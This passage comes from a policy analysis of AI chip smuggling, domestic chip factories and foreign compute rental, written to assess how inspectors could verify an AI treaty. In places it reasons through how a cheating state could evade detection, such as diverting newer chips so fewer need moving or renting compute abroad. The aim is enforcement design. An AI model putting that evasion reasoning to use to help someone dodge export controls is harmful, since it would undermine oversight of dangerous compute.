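However, exposure often came after much of the hardware had gone. Under a treaty, inspectors would still benefit from a late discovery, because they would learn that a hidden stock existed and could estimate its size, though they might not learn where it was. The criminal cases mostly target sellers and brokers, so a state with several suppliers could lose one and keep all the chips it had already received.

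These cases are a poor basis for estimating the risk of discovery because they include only networks that investigators caught. If they caught ALX Solutions after 20 shipments, that would suggest a risk of about one in 20 per shipment, but other networks may have made 100 shipments without attracting attention.

The length of known cases has the same defect. Suppose 100 networks started 30 months ago and each faced a 2% monthly risk of discovery. By now investigators would have caught about 45 of them, after an average of 14 months. If the monthly risk were only 0.5%, they would have caught about 14, after an average of 15 months. The caught networks would have lasted about equally long in both cases, although the risk was four times as high in the first. Investigators could tell the two cases apart only if they knew how many networks they had missed.

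Epoch AI therefore had to assume what share of diverted compute is detected. Its median was about 25%, with a low of 10% and a high of 60% or 80% in different parts of the report, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Taken at face value, they imply a true total of 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10%, and about 350,000 at 80%. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine tenths of the known total, so a single undiscovered network of similar size would add considerably to it.

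Treaty inspectors might also catch more than American officials did. CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling cases likely made $140 million in profit, while the annual budget for enforcing all US export controls was $55 million. Punishments have sometimes been mild as well. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day. The smugglers in these cases faced a poorly funded agency, so a cheater facing well-funded inspectors could expect worse odds.

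### Whether buyers wanted the newest chips

Many buyers of smuggled chips apparently wanted the latest ones, as we would expect if old chips quickly lose their usefulness. Epoch AI estimates that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 belonged to Nvidia's H100 generation and the rest were older A100s. CNAS put the H100 generation's share at about 67%. In 2025 roughly half were Blackwells, which had just come onto the market. Epoch AI's medians imply that the average smuggled chip had 0.94 times the capacity of an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 times in 2025. In 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of the still newer B300, according to Tom's Hardware.

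Obsolescence is only one possible reason for this pattern. A network that diverts new servers gets whatever manufacturers are building at the time. Newer chips also reduce the risk of discovery because smugglers need to move fewer of them. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the same compute takes less than half as many chips. A careful smuggler would therefore prefer the B200 even if old chips never lost their value.

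Some buyers did accept older chips. Epoch AI attributes 400 A100s to the Janford Realtor case, though Maruccia mentions H100s and H200s instead.

Legal sales are further evidence that Chinese buyers valued slower chips. Before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of this slower chip, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Epoch AI estimates that those chips provided about 220,000 H100e, which works out to roughly $80,000 per H100e. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100e from the manufacturer, or $27,000 to $35,000 at black-market prices 1.5 to 2 times as high. H20 buyers therefore paid more than twice as much per unit of peak speed. The price gap was smaller relative to usefulness, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its peak speed suggests.

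The black-market premium also affects whether a cheater should hoard chips or buy them later. In the earlier five-year example, hoarding was cheaper only if smugglers charged more than 11.5 times the market price, or 1.6 times if an agreement had stopped chips from improving. At 1.5 to 2 times the market price, hoarding is a poor choice if chips keep improving and a reasonable one if they don't. An effective treaty would presumably raise the premium, making hoarding more attractive.

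Smuggled chips are also harder to repair. Maruccia notes that an Nvidia spokesman told reporters the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The pessimistic loss rate of 14% a year for a site without suppliers may therefore fit smuggled chips better than the rates for commercial data centres, unless the buyers can find their own repairers.

### Factories as a source of new chips

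A state that makes its own chips can replace its stock without smugglers. Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would therefore control factories more tightly than chips. It presumes that members may sell one another AI chips but makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. In its notes on the article, MIRI reasons that AI chips typically have a life cycle of a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for many. MIRI is especially concerned about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

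"A few years" is closer to a chip's commercial life than to its physical life, but a factory is still more dangerous than a one-time purchase because its output accumulates. If a country buys 10,000 chips once and 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, about 3,900 will be working after ten years. If it instead makes 10,000 chips at the start of each year, with the same failure rate, about 62,000 will be working after ten years.

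A factory needs spare parts, materials and skilled workers to keep producing. Iraq's weapons industry declined under sanctions, and a chip industry that relies on foreign machines could decline in the same way. Inspectors who control those supplies can therefore limit a factory's output without closing it.

China is the most important test of this approach because it designs and makes chips but still depends on foreign technology. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, its share could be around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

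Memory limits Chinese production because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and two or three companies dominate its manufacture. The other bottleneck is lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 with older machines by printing each pattern in several steps. It adds that Huawei was reportedly testing an extreme-ultraviolet prototype and hoped to start 5-nanometre production by 2026.

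Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, but to use domestic ones at extra cost when they can't get them.

These limits matter less to a treaty cheater than to a company competing with the leading American laboratories. CSIS argues that a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough once a leading model needs millions of them. A cheater with a fixed target doesn't need an ever-growing number of chips. He could also use old manufacturing methods, since Nvidia's A100 was made with a 7-nanometre process too.

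Even a small chip industry could supply a hidden project. If Nvidia produced 10 million H100e a year, an industry with 4% of that output would produce 400,000. A state that secretly diverted one twentieth of those would gain 20,000 H100e a year. Inspectors would need accurate counts of defective and finished chips to notice a loss of this size. CSIS expects China to keep its manufacturing capacity and share of usable chips secret, which would make such counts difficult without access to the factories.

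Inspectors should start with the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and advanced processors, then move on to packaging, testing and server assembly. There are few such plants, and MIRI's notes describe the supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Counting chips at the factory would also help against smuggling, because inspectors could compare the chips that left with those that arrived at declared data centres. If monitoring and smuggling prevention proved infeasible, the notes suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether, which would also mean losing their legitimate uses.

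### Renting chips abroad

A cheater could also rent time in a foreign data centre instead of stockpiling chips. The cheater would take home a trained model and leave the data centre's owner to deal with wear and obsolescence. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with data for building AI models on Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models back to China. Epoch AI leaves such arrangements out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them at the time.

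Far more compute is available for rent than smugglers have delivered. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an informal estimate based partly on company disclosures, suggests that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. The 9 million figure is an upper limit on the supply, and Chinese customers probably used only a fraction of it.

Washington began to restrict remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit applies to the combined compute of linked data centres and includes access through intermediaries. Chips already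 in place can fall under the rule if their owner starts serving such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Renting has a serious disadvantage for a cheater, because the data centre's owner can cut him off during a training run. The owner also has records of his payments and chip use. But inspectors who count the chips will find none missing. To discover the cheating, they must establish who the customer really is and what the chips are computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme for identifying customers, or something like it, to enforce even its existing rules.

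The American limit is also too high for a strict AI treaty. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need just over two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, but they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 39 days.
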